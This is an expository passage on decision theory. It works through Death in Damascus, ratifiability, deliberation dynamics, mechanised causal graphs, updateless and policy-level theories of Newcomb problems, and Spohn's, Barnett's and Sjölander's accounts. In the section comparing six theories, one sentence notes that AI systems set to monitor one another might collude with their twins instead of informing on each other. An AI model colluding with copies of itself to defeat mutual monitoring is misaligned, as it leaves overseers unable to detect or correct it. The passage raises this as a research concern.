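Let *x* be her probability that she will go to Aleppo. The book names Aleppo with probability

0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.98x

Setting the act leaves this probability alone, so her chances of survival are

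Pr(survive | do(Aleppo)) = 0.99 − 0.98x

Pr(survive | do(Damascus)) = 0.01 + 0.98x

| Probability of going to Aleppo (x) | Survival if she sets Aleppo | Survival if she sets Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25.5% | 74.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 99% |

Each city looks worse the more likely she is to go there. If she leans towards Aleppo, the book probably names Aleppo, which gives her a reason to go to Damascus. If she then leans towards Damascus, she has a reason to go to Aleppo instead. Where x is the probability that she goes to Aleppo, the book is equally likely to name either city only when 0.99 − 0.98x = 0.01 + 0.98x, which gives x = 0.5.

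An evidential decision theorist doesn't have this trouble. The traveller's chance of survival is 1% conditional on either act, so she may choose either. Fusco notes that in causal decision theory the values of acts often depend on the agent's expectations. She follows Joyce in regarding Newcomb's problem as unusual because the ranking of the acts stays fixed while their values change.

The traveller can also foresee that she will regret whatever she does. Arntzenius (2007) argues in *No Regrets* that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee such regret. His principle of Desire Reflection, which is meant to capture this, requires the present value of an option to equal the average of the values one expects to give it later. Evidential decision theory violates the principle. In Arntzenius's example, Mary faces a Newcomb problem with $10 in place of the million, $1 in place of the thousand,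 and a predictor that is 90% reliable. One-boxing is worth $9 to her and two-boxing $2. She enters her choice on a computer and then sees what is in the boxes. If she doesn't fully trust her memory of what she entered, two-boxing will be worth $1 more to her than one-boxing whatever she sees, and she knows this beforehand.

Arntzenius shows that causal decision theory satisfies the principle in Newcomb's problem. It also satisfies the principle in Death in Damascus, but there the principle does not prevent regret. At x = 0.5 the traveller expects to rate Aleppo at 1% if she goes there and at 99% if she doesn't. The average is 50%, her present rating of Aleppo, as the principle requires. Yet she always gives the low rating to the city she has chosen. Arntzenius regards this instability as a more serious problem for causal decision theory than the "why ain'cha rich" argument, which he dismisses.

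### Ratifiability

In 1983 Jeffrey proposed a test for whether an agent can stand by its choice. An act is ratifiable if, given the probabilities the agent would have once it had finally decided on that act, no other act has a higher expected utility. The test requires the agent to imagine deciding on one act and performing another, which is the same kind of departure from its policy that the do-operator allows.

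In Newcomb's problem two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not, because taking both boxes stays ahead whichever act the agent has decided on.

Neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus, because a traveller who has settled on one puts the chance of surviving there at 1% and in the other at 99%. In other problems, too many options pass the test. In Fusco's first New Jersey problem, a near-perfect predictor has left money only in the town it predicted the resident would choose. Staying home and going to Secaucus are both ratifiable, because a resident who has decided on either town thinks the money is there and not in the other.

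### Deliberation as a process

Brian Skyrms responded to such cases in 1990 by treating deliberation as a series of small adjustments. The agent compares the value of each act with the value of the status quo, which is the average value of its acts weighted by their current probabilities. It then slightly raises the probability of acts valued above this average and slightly lowers the probability of acts valued below it. It updates its beliefs about the prediction to match and repeats the process until nothing changes, a state called a deliberational equilibrium.

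Suppose the traveller starts at x = 0.4. Her chance of survival is 59.8% in Aleppo and 40.2% in Damascus, and the status quo is worth

0.4 × 0.598 + 0.6 × 0.402 = 0.4804

Going to Aleppo gives her a better chance of survival than the 48.04% she currently expects, so *x*, her probability of going there, rises. As *x* rises, Aleppo's advantage shrinks, and if she adjusts in small enough steps, *x* settles at 0.5. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is always the better option, so the same process ends with the agent certain that it will take both.

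In the New Jersey case, the result depends on the resident's initial probability of going. Staying and going are equally good when this probability is 0.4. Skyrms's rule takes her to the $10 in Hoboken if she starts below 0.4 and to the $15 in Secaucus if she starts above it. A resident who starts at 0.25 could reach the $15 only by passing through beliefs that lower the value of the status quo from about $6.56 to $6 before it rises. Fusco favours a version of the theory that permits this.

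However, a version of this kind can't simply aim for the beliefs that make the status quo most valuable. In Newcomb's problem, the status quo is worth $11,000 to an agent that is certain it will take both boxes and $990,000 to one that is certain it will take only one. These are the values evidential decision theory assigns to the two choices, so an agent that could choose its beliefs to maximize them would become a one-boxer. To remain a causal theory, the account has to limit the agent to ratifiable end points.

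Joyce, who developed his account in papers of 2012 and 2018, holds that the process matters because the agent's own inclinations are evidence she can get just by deliberating. A traveller who notices that she is leaning towards Aleppo has learned something about the book. If she acted on the values she had at x = 0.4, she would ignore evidence she could have had by thinking a little longer. She should therefore act only on the values she has in equilibrium.

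The obvious objection is that at equilibrium she only believes she is equally likely to go to either city, and she still has to go to one. Joyce answers that both cities are now permissible, so she may simply pick one. But once she notices which one she has picked, it looks far worse than the other. Picking ends her deliberation, but it doesn't give her a reason that would hold up if she deliberated further.

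Arntzenius's deliberational decision theory treats the end of deliberation as itself a decision, a mixed one that gives each act a probability. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities. He tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

### Mixed choices and what the predictor foresees

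An undecided traveller is in a different position from one who tosses a coin. If she is balanced at x = 0.5 and then picks Aleppo on a whim, a good enough copy of her probably had the same whim. She calculated a 50% chance of surviving, but only 1% of travellers who choose this way survive. Tossing a coin can improve her odds if the predictor can't foresee how it will land.

Let *p* be the chance that the coin sends her to Aleppo. Suppose first that the predictor's copy tosses a coin of its own with the same odds, and that the book records the copy's destination correctly 99% of the time. The traveller survives with probability

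p(0.99 − 0.98p) + (1 − p)(0.01 + 0.98p) = 0.01 + 1.96p(1 − p)

This has the same form as the value of the status quo in Skyrms's process, with the odds of a coin replacing the traveller's belief about what she will choose. It is highest, at 50%, when the coin is fair.

A predictor that knows the coin's odds but not its result can only guess when the coin is fair, but it can do better when the coin is uneven by writing down the likelier city. If it identifies that city correctly 99% of the time, the agent survives with probability 0.99 × min(p, 1 − p) + 0.01 × max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability that the coin sends her to a given one of the two cities.

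Now suppose the predictor can predict the result of the toss. This is possible if the traveller is a program whose "coin" is a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure that computes random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. A copy with the same seed gets the same result. If the book names the resulting city 99% of the time, she survives 1% of the time, however the coin is weighted.

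| Chance that the coin says Aleppo (p) | Copy tosses its own coin | Predictor writes the likelier city | Predictor foresees the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 48.0% | 40.2% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 18.6% | 10.8% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Whether the toss is ratifiable also depends on the predictor. If the predictor sees only the odds, a traveller who has decided to toss a fair coin has a 50% chance whether she tosses it or walks straight to either city, so she has no reason to change her mind. If the copy shares her seed, tossing gives her a 1% chance, because the seed determines both the toss and the book's entry. But she doesn't know how the coin will land, so she thinks the book is equally likely to name either city, and walking straight to either one appears to give her a 50% chance. Tossing is therefore not ratifiable, and neither is going to Aleppo or to Damascus.

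Causal decision theory still has a problem if the traveller can use a fair coin that Death can't predict but must pay a small fee for it. Arif Ahmed argued in 2014 that a traveller who follows the theory won't pay. Whatever *x* is, she calculates that at least one city gives her a 50% or better chance of survival, while the coin gives her a 50% chance and costs the fee, so she turns it down. Half of the travellers who buy the coin survive, compared with one in a hundred of those who don't. Two-boxers can say that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor gave one-boxers better options, but here Death offered every traveller the same coin at the same price.

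## Intervening on the policy in a mechanised causal graph

The traveller who turns down the coin takes the entry in Death's book as given, no matter how she chooses a city. An agent that follows policy-level causal decision theory sets its policy, Π, instead of its act, and works out how everything downstream of the policy would change, including a forecast made by copying it. The agent therefore needs a graph that includes the policy as a variable and shows what responds to it.

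### Rules as variables

An ordinary causal graph shows which variables influence which, but it treats the probabilities behind those influences as fixed and has no nodes for them. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) add these nodes. They call the original variables *object-level variables* and give each one an extra parent, its *mechanism variable*. The value of the mechanism variable is the full set of probabilities for the object-level variable, given each combination of its other parents' values. For example, if a garden sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 10% of other days, those two percentages are the value of its mechanism variable, and a gardener who reprograms the timer changes that value. The mechanism variable for an agent's act is the agent's policy.

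Given all the mechanisms, the probabilities of the object-level variables have the usual product form, with each variable's mechanism (m) listed beside its other parents:

Pr(v₁, …, vₙ | m₁, …, mₙ) = ∏ᵢ Pr(vᵢ | paᵢ, mᵢ)

The result is a mechanised causal graph. Its mechanisms can have arrows between them too, and such an arrow means that one mechanism responds to another. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

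0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30, so its policy is to go right. If somebody changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse is aware of this, the two figures swap and the mouse goes left. Its policy therefore has an incoming arrow from the mechanism that places the cheese.

The mouse can learn of the change by playing many rounds. Kenton and colleagues use this to explain the difference between mechanism-level and object-level interventions. An intervention on a mechanism affects every round, so the mouse can adapt to it. An intervention on an object-level variable affects a single round after the mouse has finished learning, so if the cheese moves just once, the mouse still runs to the right.

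Hammond and colleagues give a hiring example in which this difference matters a great deal. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and a university degree costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm sees only whether the worker has a degree. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. In one equilibrium of this game, nobody goes to university, and the firm would reject anyone who did. If someone forces a worker to get a degree without the firm's knowledge, the firm rejects the worker, whose average payoff is −1.5. If instead the firm knows that the worker's policy is to get a degree whatever their temperament, a degree carries no information about temperament, and the firm does better by hiring (0.5 on average) than by rejecting (−0.5). The worker's average payoff is then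 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. The worker gets a degree in both cases, but the firm's policy responds to the worker's policy only in the second.

Much work on causal inference assumes that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one doesn't change the others and knowing one doesn't help predict the others. For example, temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however mountainous the country is. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails whenever an agent adapts its policy to its surroundings. It also fails in Newcomb's problem, because how the predictor forecasts depends on the agent's policy.

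The published definitions differ on whether a graph may contain this last arrow. Hammond and colleagues allow an arrow between mechanisms only if it leads into an agent's policy, so they would have to treat the predictor as a second agent whose policy is its way of forecasting. Kenton and colleagues allow an arrow between any two mechanisms, and even loops of such arrows, provided the object-level variables form no loop. MacDermott and colleagues, who use mechanised graphs to compare decision theories, draw the arrow directly from the agent's policy to the predictor's mechanism.

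### Setting the policy in Newcomb's problem

Let M be the mechanism of the prediction. If the agent's policy is to one-box, M gives a forecast of one-boxing a probability of 0.99, and if the policy is to two-box, M gives it a probability of 0.01. The mechanisms of the box and the payoff never change in this problem, so the graph can leave them out. Its arrows are

Π → D, Π → M, M → P, P → B, D → U, B → U

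This is the earlier graph of Newcomb's problem with M added between the policy and the prediction. The arrow from Π to M represents how the predictor responds to the policy, and the arrow from M to P represents the 1% chance that a particular prediction is wrong.

The intervention do(Π = π) gives the agent the policy π, regardless of what would otherwise have determined its policy. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, call this a hard mechanism-level intervention, because it puts all the probability on a single value of a mechanism, just as do(D = d) puts all of it on a single act. The intervention cuts any arrows into Π and no others. In the joint probability, the factor Pr(Π) drops out and the rest stay:

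Pr(D | π) × Pr(M | π) × Pr(P | M) × Pr(B | P) × Pr(U | D, B)

Both arrows out of Π are still in place. If the agent sets the one-boxing policy, it takes one box, and the box is full with probability 0.99. If it sets the two-boxing policy, it takes both, and the box is full with probability 0.01. From here the arithmetic is the evidential theorist's:

E[U | do(Π = one-box)] = $990,000

E[U | do(Π = two-box)] = $11,000

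The table compares this with the two act-based calculations. The figures for do(D) assume that the agent starts out thinking either policy equally likely.

| Operation | Factor that drops out | Chance of a full box if one-boxing | Chance of a full box if two-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on D | none | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| do(D) | Pr(D given Π) | 0.50 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
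| do(Π) | Pr(Π) | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Conditioning on the act and setting the policy give the same numbers here, although a policy-level agent reasons only from cause to effect. The numbers match because the act reveals the policy exactly and nothing in this graph influences the policy, so learning the policy and setting it give the same probabilities for the other variables.

The factor Pr(Π) represents the agent's beliefs about its own policy, and intervening on the policy removes it. A policy-level agent therefore doesn't need *r*, its probability that it will one-box, and its calculation works even if Spohn and Levi are right that a deliberating agent has no such probability. Death in Damascus also stops being unstable, because the policies of going to Aleppo and going to Damascus each give the traveller a 1% chance of survival, whatever she expects to do. If Death cannot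 foresee a coin toss, the policy of following the coin gives her a 50% chance, so a traveller who chooses between policies will pay a small fee for the coin.

The best policy in Newcomb's problem is to one-box, but one-boxing is still not ratifiable, so an agent that evaluates each act separately would prefer to two-box.

MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would measure each kind of effect. To estimate the effects of do(D), an experimenter finds agents similar to the decision-maker and assigns them *acts* at random, in a way no predictor could foresee. To estimate the effects of do(Π), the experimenter assigns them *policies* at random, and the predictor then reads those policies. On average, agents who take both boxes would earn $1,000 more in the first experiment, and agents who take one box would earn $979,000 more in the second. A causal decision theorist can accept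 both results but still has to say which experiment resembles the situation of an agent already standing in front of the boxes. That depends on what the policy is in the physical world and on when the predictor examined it.

Game theorists describe the same contrast as one between equilibrium and commitment. Suppose the predictor is a second agent that wants to forecast correctly. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given the other's. Whatever the predictor's policy is, the first agent gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, so in equilibrium it takes both and the predictor forecasts this. The first agent would do far better if it could commit to one-boxing beforehand and the predictor saw the commitment. Mishra and colleagues extend the theory to such commitments, and to interventions that only some of the agents can see. If the agent changes its policy and the predictor doesn't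 see the change, M keeps responding to the old policy. The box is then full with the same probability as before, and an agent that switches to two-boxing gains $1,000. In policy-level causal decision theory, do(Π) is an intervention that the predictor can see.

Kenton and colleagues found the same structure while looking for a way to detect agents from experimental data. In one of their examples, an agent's act has no effect on its own utility, but its policy does, because a second agent's policy responds to it. Their procedure does not identify the first as an agent, because it relies on the assumption that agents do not exploit influence they have only through their policies. They leave open which agents would learn to do so.

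### Transparent Newcomb

In a variant of Newcomb's problem that MacDermott and colleagues trace to Gibbard and Harper, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box *if it sees the box is full*. Its predictions are again 99% accurate.

The graph gains an arrow from B to D, because the agent sees what is in the box before it acts. A policy now has to say what to do in front of a full box and what to do in front of an empty one, which makes four deterministic policies. M responds only to the first half of the policy, the part about the full box. An agent that would take both boxes in either case expects

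0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000

An agent that would take one box if it is full, and both if it is empty, expects

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10 = $990,010

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 | $990,000 |
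| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 | $10,010 |

The best policy earns $10 more on average than unconditional one-boxing because the agent collects the $1,000 in the one case in a hundred where the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. This policy, which takes one box when it is full, also beats always taking both with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is equally accurate for both kinds of agent, its accuracy only needs to exceed 1000/1999, or about 50.03%.

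With four possible policies, an agent's act may not reveal its whole policy. If the agent takes both boxes when the second is empty, an onlooker cannot tell whether it would have left the thousand had the second box been full. In ordinary Newcomb, the act reveals the whole policy.

Suppose an agent sees the million in the second box before choosing. Act-level causal decision theory values taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking only the second at $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same values, because the agent already knows what is in the box and its act provides no further evidence about it. Agents following either theory therefore take both boxes when the second is full. The predictor foresees this, so they find the second box empty 99% of the time and win $11,000 on average. Evidential agents win more than causal agents in Newcomb's problem, but the two do equally badly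 here.

### Setting the policy and ignoring the update

It may seem that the agent only has to evaluate policies instead of acts to arrive at $990,010. That is not enough. Suppose that the agent sets its policy but still conditions on the full box in front of it:

E[U | do(Π = take one if full), B = full] = $1,000,000

E[U | do(Π = always take both), B = full] = $1,001,000

The first policy was better because it made a full box 99% likely instead of 1% likely. Given that the box is full, this advantage disappears, because the box is then full under either policy. In the graph, conditioning on B blocks the path from the policy through the predictor to the payoff, since that path runs through B. Only the path through the act remains, and on that path taking both boxes adds $1,000.

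The opposite half-measure, setting the act as in act-level causal decision theory but ignoring what the agent sees, also fails. The agent then calculates that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, as in ordinary Newcomb's problem. It would also decide badly in everyday life, since it would ignore the forecast when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

| | Agent conditions on the full box | Agent does not condition on it |
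|---|---|---|
| Agent sets its act | Takes both | Takes both |
| Agent sets its policy | Takes both | Takes one if full, both if empty |

An agent has to make both changes to act as it would have committed itself to act. MacDermott and colleagues call the combination *updatelessness* because the agent evaluates its options without first updating its beliefs on what it has observed. The name goes back to a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai. An updateless agent still responds to its observations. Its policy has an entry for each thing it might see, and when it sees a full box, it follows the entry for a full box. It only refrains from using the observation to choose the policy.

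The argument for updatelessness starts with an agent that has not yet seen the boxes. At that point, a causal or evidential agent would pay up to $979,010 to bind itself to take one box if the second is full. An agent that acts as if it had bound itself gets the same $990,010 without needing a way to bind itself. This holds only if the predictor can tell that the agent acts this way, which it can do by running a copy of the agent's policy.

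However, an agent that sees the million can check every premise of the argument for taking both boxes. The million is there, and nothing the agent does now will remove it. Among agents who face a full box, those who take both leave with $1,001,000 and those who take one leave with $1,000,000. Joyce replied to "why ain'cha rich?" that we should compare agents who have the same options, and these agents can see that they do. The updateless agent has to answer that agents who would take both face a full box only about one time in a hundred. This is a good reason to want a policy of taking one box before the predictor makes its forecast. The two sides disagree about whether it is also a reason for an agent that never made any commitment to leave $1,000 behind afterwards, and the calculations don't settle this. They do show that an agent that updates will want one policy before it looks and act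 on another afterwards, even though it learns nothing unexpected about how the problem works.

### Predictions that the agent can falsify

The phrase "upon seeing it full" in the description of Transparent Newcomb is essential. Some versions leave it out, so that the predictor fills the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will one-box. Suppose an agent's policy is to one-box if the second box is empty and two-box if it is full. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box, and the agent takes both. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes one. Both forecasts are wrong, which contradicts the premise that the predictor is accurate.

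The difficulty appears in the graph as a loop. If the prediction depends on the act, the arrows run from D to P, from P to B, and from B back to D, since the agent sees the box before acting. Hammond and colleagues note that a causal model with loops can have many solutions or none. With a perfect predictor, the model of the contrary agent has none. The model of an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full has two. A forecast of one-boxing leads to a full box and one-boxing, and a forecast of two-boxing leads to an empty box and two-boxing. Either forecast would come true, and the problem description does not determine which one the predictor makes.

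Denying that the act *causes* the prediction would not help. MacDermott and colleagues point out that even the purely statistical claim fails. The box is supposed to be full in 99% of the cases in which the agent takes one box, but for the contrary agent it is full in none of them.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham dealt with the problem by forbidding agents to follow such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead change what the predictor forecasts. They require an accurate prediction to depend on the agent's policy, not on its act. A forecast of what the agent would do on seeing a full box meets this requirement because it concerns one entry in the policy. The arrows then run Π → M → P → B → D, and none leads back to the policy. Any probabilities for the forecast given the policy are compatible with any way the agent acts on what it sees.

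Under this rule the contrary agent is an ordinary agent with a bad policy, the one worth $10,010 in the table. The predictor is right 99% of the time about what this agent would do with a full box, so it usually leaves the box empty. The predictor can make its forecast by showing a full box to a copy of the agent and watching what the copy does. The real agent usually doesn't see a full box, so its act does not test the forecast. Verifying the 99% accuracy would require examining agents' policies, or putting agents in front of full boxes regardless of the forecast.

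### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised graphs to sort decision theories along two dimensions. The first is how a theory connects the agent's option to the rest of the world. An evidential theory conditions on the option, while a causal theory intervenes on it in a graph of physical causes. A functional theory also intervenes, but in a graph where the logical consequences of the output of the agent's algorithm count as effects, so setting the output changes it everywhere the algorithm runs. The second dimension is whether the theory is *updateful*, evaluating acts given the agent's observations, or *updateless*, evaluating policies without conditioning on those observations.

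The last column of the table below concerns a Prisoners' Dilemma against an opponent with the same source code. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, a prisoner cooperates by leaving the thousand and defects by taking it.

| Theory | What the agent maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, box full | Twin Prisoners' Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | E[U given D, observations] | One box | Both | Cooperate |
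| Updateful causal | E[U given do(D), observations] | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful functional | E[U given do(D), observations], logical graph | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | E[U given Π] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | E[U given do(Π)] | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional | E[U given do(Π)], logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

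The first row is standard evidential decision theory, the second is act-level causal decision theory, the fifth is policy-level causal decision theory, and the sixth is functional decision theory. In the original version of functional decision theory, the agent chooses the algorithm's output for the present observation. MacDermott and colleagues simplify this by having the agent choose the whole policy. They know of no earlier discussion of updateful functional decision theory. To model it, they suggest reversing the arrow from the policy to the act, so that the choice of act logically determines the agent's policy.

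Updateless causal and updateless functional decision theory differ only in how they treat the agent's twin. In a graph of physical causes, the shared source code produces both the agent's policy and its twin's, so intervening on one does not change the other. A functional agent instead treats the twin's policy as a consequence of its own. Some proposals for keeping powerful AI systems honest have several systems monitor one another, in the hope that they reach an equilibrium in which each informs on the rest. MacDermott and colleagues note that systems that cooperate with their twins might collude instead.

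Updateless evidential and updateless causal decision theory also give different verdicts when something influences both the policy and the payoff. In the example of the gene that causes both smoking and cancer, suppose the gene causes smoking by disposing people to adopt a policy of smoking. Adopting the policy is then evidence of having the gene, so conditioning on Π counts against smoking. The intervention do(Π) cuts the arrow from the gene to the policy, which removes this reason not to smoke. Philosophers dispute whether this problem is well defined, and MacDermott and colleagues do not give it much weight. They think updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for the functional theory, whose verdicts it matches in all three columns. It also needs less information. An evidential agent can learn its probabilities by observing similar agents, and a causal agent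 can in principle learn them from the randomised experiments described above. But nobody has said what experiment would reveal the effects of a logical intervention.

The second dimension combines the move from D to Π with the decision to stop conditioning on observations, two changes that the Transparent Newcomb calculations kept separate. MacDermott and colleagues justify combining them by saying that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observations would choose differently by intervening on its policy than by intervening on its act. For causal theories, ordinary Newcomb seems to be such a problem. The agent has no relevant observations to condition on, yet it takes two boxes if it intervenes on D and one if it intervenes on Π. An agent that maximised E[U | do(Π), observations] in a graph of physical causes would take one box in Newcomb's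 problem, take both when it sees the million in Transparent Newcomb, and defect against its twin. None of the six theories in the table gives all three verdicts. Policy-level causal decision theory therefore one-boxes in the original problem entirely because it intervenes on Π, and an agent can do that while still updating on everything it sees.

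## Policies as physical causes of the prediction

Policy-level causal decision theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the agent sets its policy Π and the prediction responds to Π. In a graph of physical causes, the arrow from Π to the prediction is a factual claim. The policy must be a physical thing that exists before the predictor makes its prediction, determines the act, and affects the prediction. Otherwise, do(Π) leaves the contents of the box unchanged.

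The problem description guarantees only that the act and the forecast have a common cause. That cause could be the agent's decision procedure, or a gene or an upbringing that shaped the procedure. The agent can much more plausibly claim to control its procedure than to control its genes.

### The decision as a common cause

Wolfgang Spohn, who had defended two-boxing since 1976, argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that causal decision theorists should take one box. He begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983). A scientist offers someone $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that they intend to drink a toxin the following noon. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness but no lasting harm. The payment depends only on the scan, so by noon drinking the toxin would bring nothing but sickness. Anyone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention sincerely.

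An ordinary decision graph of the puzzle contains the act, the scan, the payment and the sickness, but not the intention. Spohn adds a node for the agent's *decision situation*, meaning its beliefs, its desires and the intention they lead to, and calls the result a reflexive decision graph. If the agent decides only at noon, the decision situation influences the act but not the scan, and the agent should refuse to drink. If the agent decides before midnight, the decision situation influences both, and the agent should decide to drink because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. Spohn holds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so the agent then drinks at noon.

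Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with arrows from the decision situation to the act and to the prediction. Ellery Eells had drawn a similar graph in 1982, but in his version an unidentified common cause influences the prediction directly and influences the act only through the decision situation. In Eells's graph, an agent that knows its own decision situation learns nothing more about the common cause from its act, so it takes both boxes.

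Spohn recovers an ordinary decision graph by deleting the decision situation according to fixed rules. If A influences C and C influences B, deleting C leaves an arrow from A to B. If C is a common cause of A and B, deleting C leaves an arrow from the earlier of the two to the later. The agent then cuts all arrows into its own act, as it does in any intervention on the act. In Newcomb's problem the forecast comes before the act, so the rules produce an arrow from the forecast to the act. The agent cuts this arrow, which leaves the standard graph, in which the agent takes both boxes.

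Spohn therefore changes the second rule for decision situations. When the agent deletes one, the new arrow always runs from the act to the other effect, even if that effect happened first. In Newcomb's problem this gives an arrow from the act to the prediction, which makes one-boxing the better act. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow" and denies that it is backward causation, because an arrow in a reduced graph can stand for a common cause that the graph leaves out.

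The argument for one-boxing depends entirely on this change. Spohn justifies it on the grounds that the timing of an effect does not affect the causal structure. If the predictor ran its copy after the agent had acted, there would be an arrow from the act to the forecast even under the unmodified rule, and the agent would take one box. It would be strange for the advice to depend on this timing. Lewis also thought that the timing was irrelevant, but he concluded that the agent should take the thousand in every case. A two-boxer can agree with Spohn that timing is irrelevant and refuse to draw the arrow for late forecasts as well.

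Spohn admits that his account has a weak point. In the toxin puzzle the scientist asks for an early decision, whereas Newcomb's agent may first hear of the boxes when standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that the agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which a person may have held for years without considering the question.

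The idea that an agent's policy physically causes the prediction is a stretch for a person, but close to literally true for a program. Code that takes one box whenever it faces Newcomb's problem has this disposition before anyone shows it any boxes, and a predictor can discover it by running the code. The common cause of the prediction and the agent's choice is then the code rather than the decision situation, because the copy faces its decision situation inside the simulation and the agent faces a separate one later, in front of the real boxes.

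### Where the policy is located

Barnett's policy-based theory treats the agent's procedure as the common cause of the act and the prediction. Barnett believes it gives the same advice as Spohn's theory but finds Spohn's decision node obscure. The agent knows which decision situation it is in, so it is certain of the node's value, and Spohn leaves describing the alternatives to later work. Barnett's policy variable, Π, instead has one value for each available act, of the form "be the kind of agent that takes this act in this decision problem".

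An earlier proposal for choosing between policies came from a debate about commitment. In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne described agents whom standard decision theory leads, one choice at a time, to disaster. The agents could have avoided this by binding themselves in advance. The three philosophers argued that such cases don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence. In his cohesive decision theory, an agent acts as it would have bound itself to act. It chooses a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. In Barnett's statement of the theory, the value of a strategy π is

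EU(π) = Σᵢ C(ICᵢ) × Σₒ ICᵢ(o : π) × U(o)

Each ICᵢ is a possible set of *initial credences*, the beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. C(ICᵢ) is the agent's present credence that these are its initial credences, and *o* runs over the outcomes. The colon is deliberately ambiguous. The theory is evidential if the colon means conditioning on π and causal if it means do(π).

Barnett objects that a Newcomb agent has reason to evaluate its choice from an earlier time, which is different from evaluating it without any evidence. Barnett's agent therefore uses all its current beliefs except what it observed between the time of Π and the act. So the date of Π determines both which forecasts the policy can influence and which observations the agent ignores.

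Barnett defines Π as the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is its original source code, which could be a file or pseudocode on a napkin, provided that a causal chain leads from it to the machine that runs the procedure. For a person, it is some collection of neurons. Π has to be the earliest such system so that any copy the predictor makes is one of its effects. It has to implement the procedure because, in a deterministic universe, the initial state determines every agent's policy, and without this requirement an agent that set Π would be setting the initial state of the universe. The requirement also excludes the programmer, whose ideas influence the code but don't implement the procedure. Two programs share one Π if they were built from the same written algorithm, but not if separate designers happened to write identical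 code.

With this definition, Barnett's theory is closer to Meacham's than Barnett suggests. A program makes all its observations after its source code is written, so an agent that ignores observations made after Π ignores everything it has ever observed. The remaining difference is that Barnett's agent can keep whatever information its designers built in.

### How much influence the policy needs

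In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) calculates how strong the influence on the prediction must be for evidential decision theory to outperform causal decision theory. His model has a variable for the decision theory a person follows, which plays much the same role as Π. Background factors such as age and education influence both this variable and the prediction. A person's decision theory influences their act, and it may also influence the prediction directly, for example if the predictor observes eye movements or neural activity that depend on it.

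Sjölander measures the performance of a theory by the average payoff if somebody made the whole population follow it, as a policy-maker might try to do through education. Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. If everyone follows theory *t*, the average payoff is

E[U(t)] = x × Pr(two-boxing under t) + z × (1 − Pr(forecast of two-boxing under t))

Followers of causal decision theory take both boxes, and followers of evidential decision theory take one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the policy-maker imposes causal instead of evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory gains *x* from the extra box and loses *z*Δ from boxes that are empty more often, so it does better if

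Δ < x/z = $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

| Effect of the theory on the forecast (Δ) | Theory with the higher average payoff | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Causal | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | Neither | $0 |
| 0.01 | Evidential | $9,000 |
| 0.98 | Evidential | $979,000 |

The result assumes that people have correct beliefs about the quantities they should maximise under their theory, and that if two theories require the same act of everyone, they also lead to the same forecasts. It also assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential theorists to take one box. This requires the probability of a two-boxing forecast to be more than 0.001 higher among people who take both boxes than among people who take one. With a predictor that is 99% accurate for each act, the difference is 0.98.

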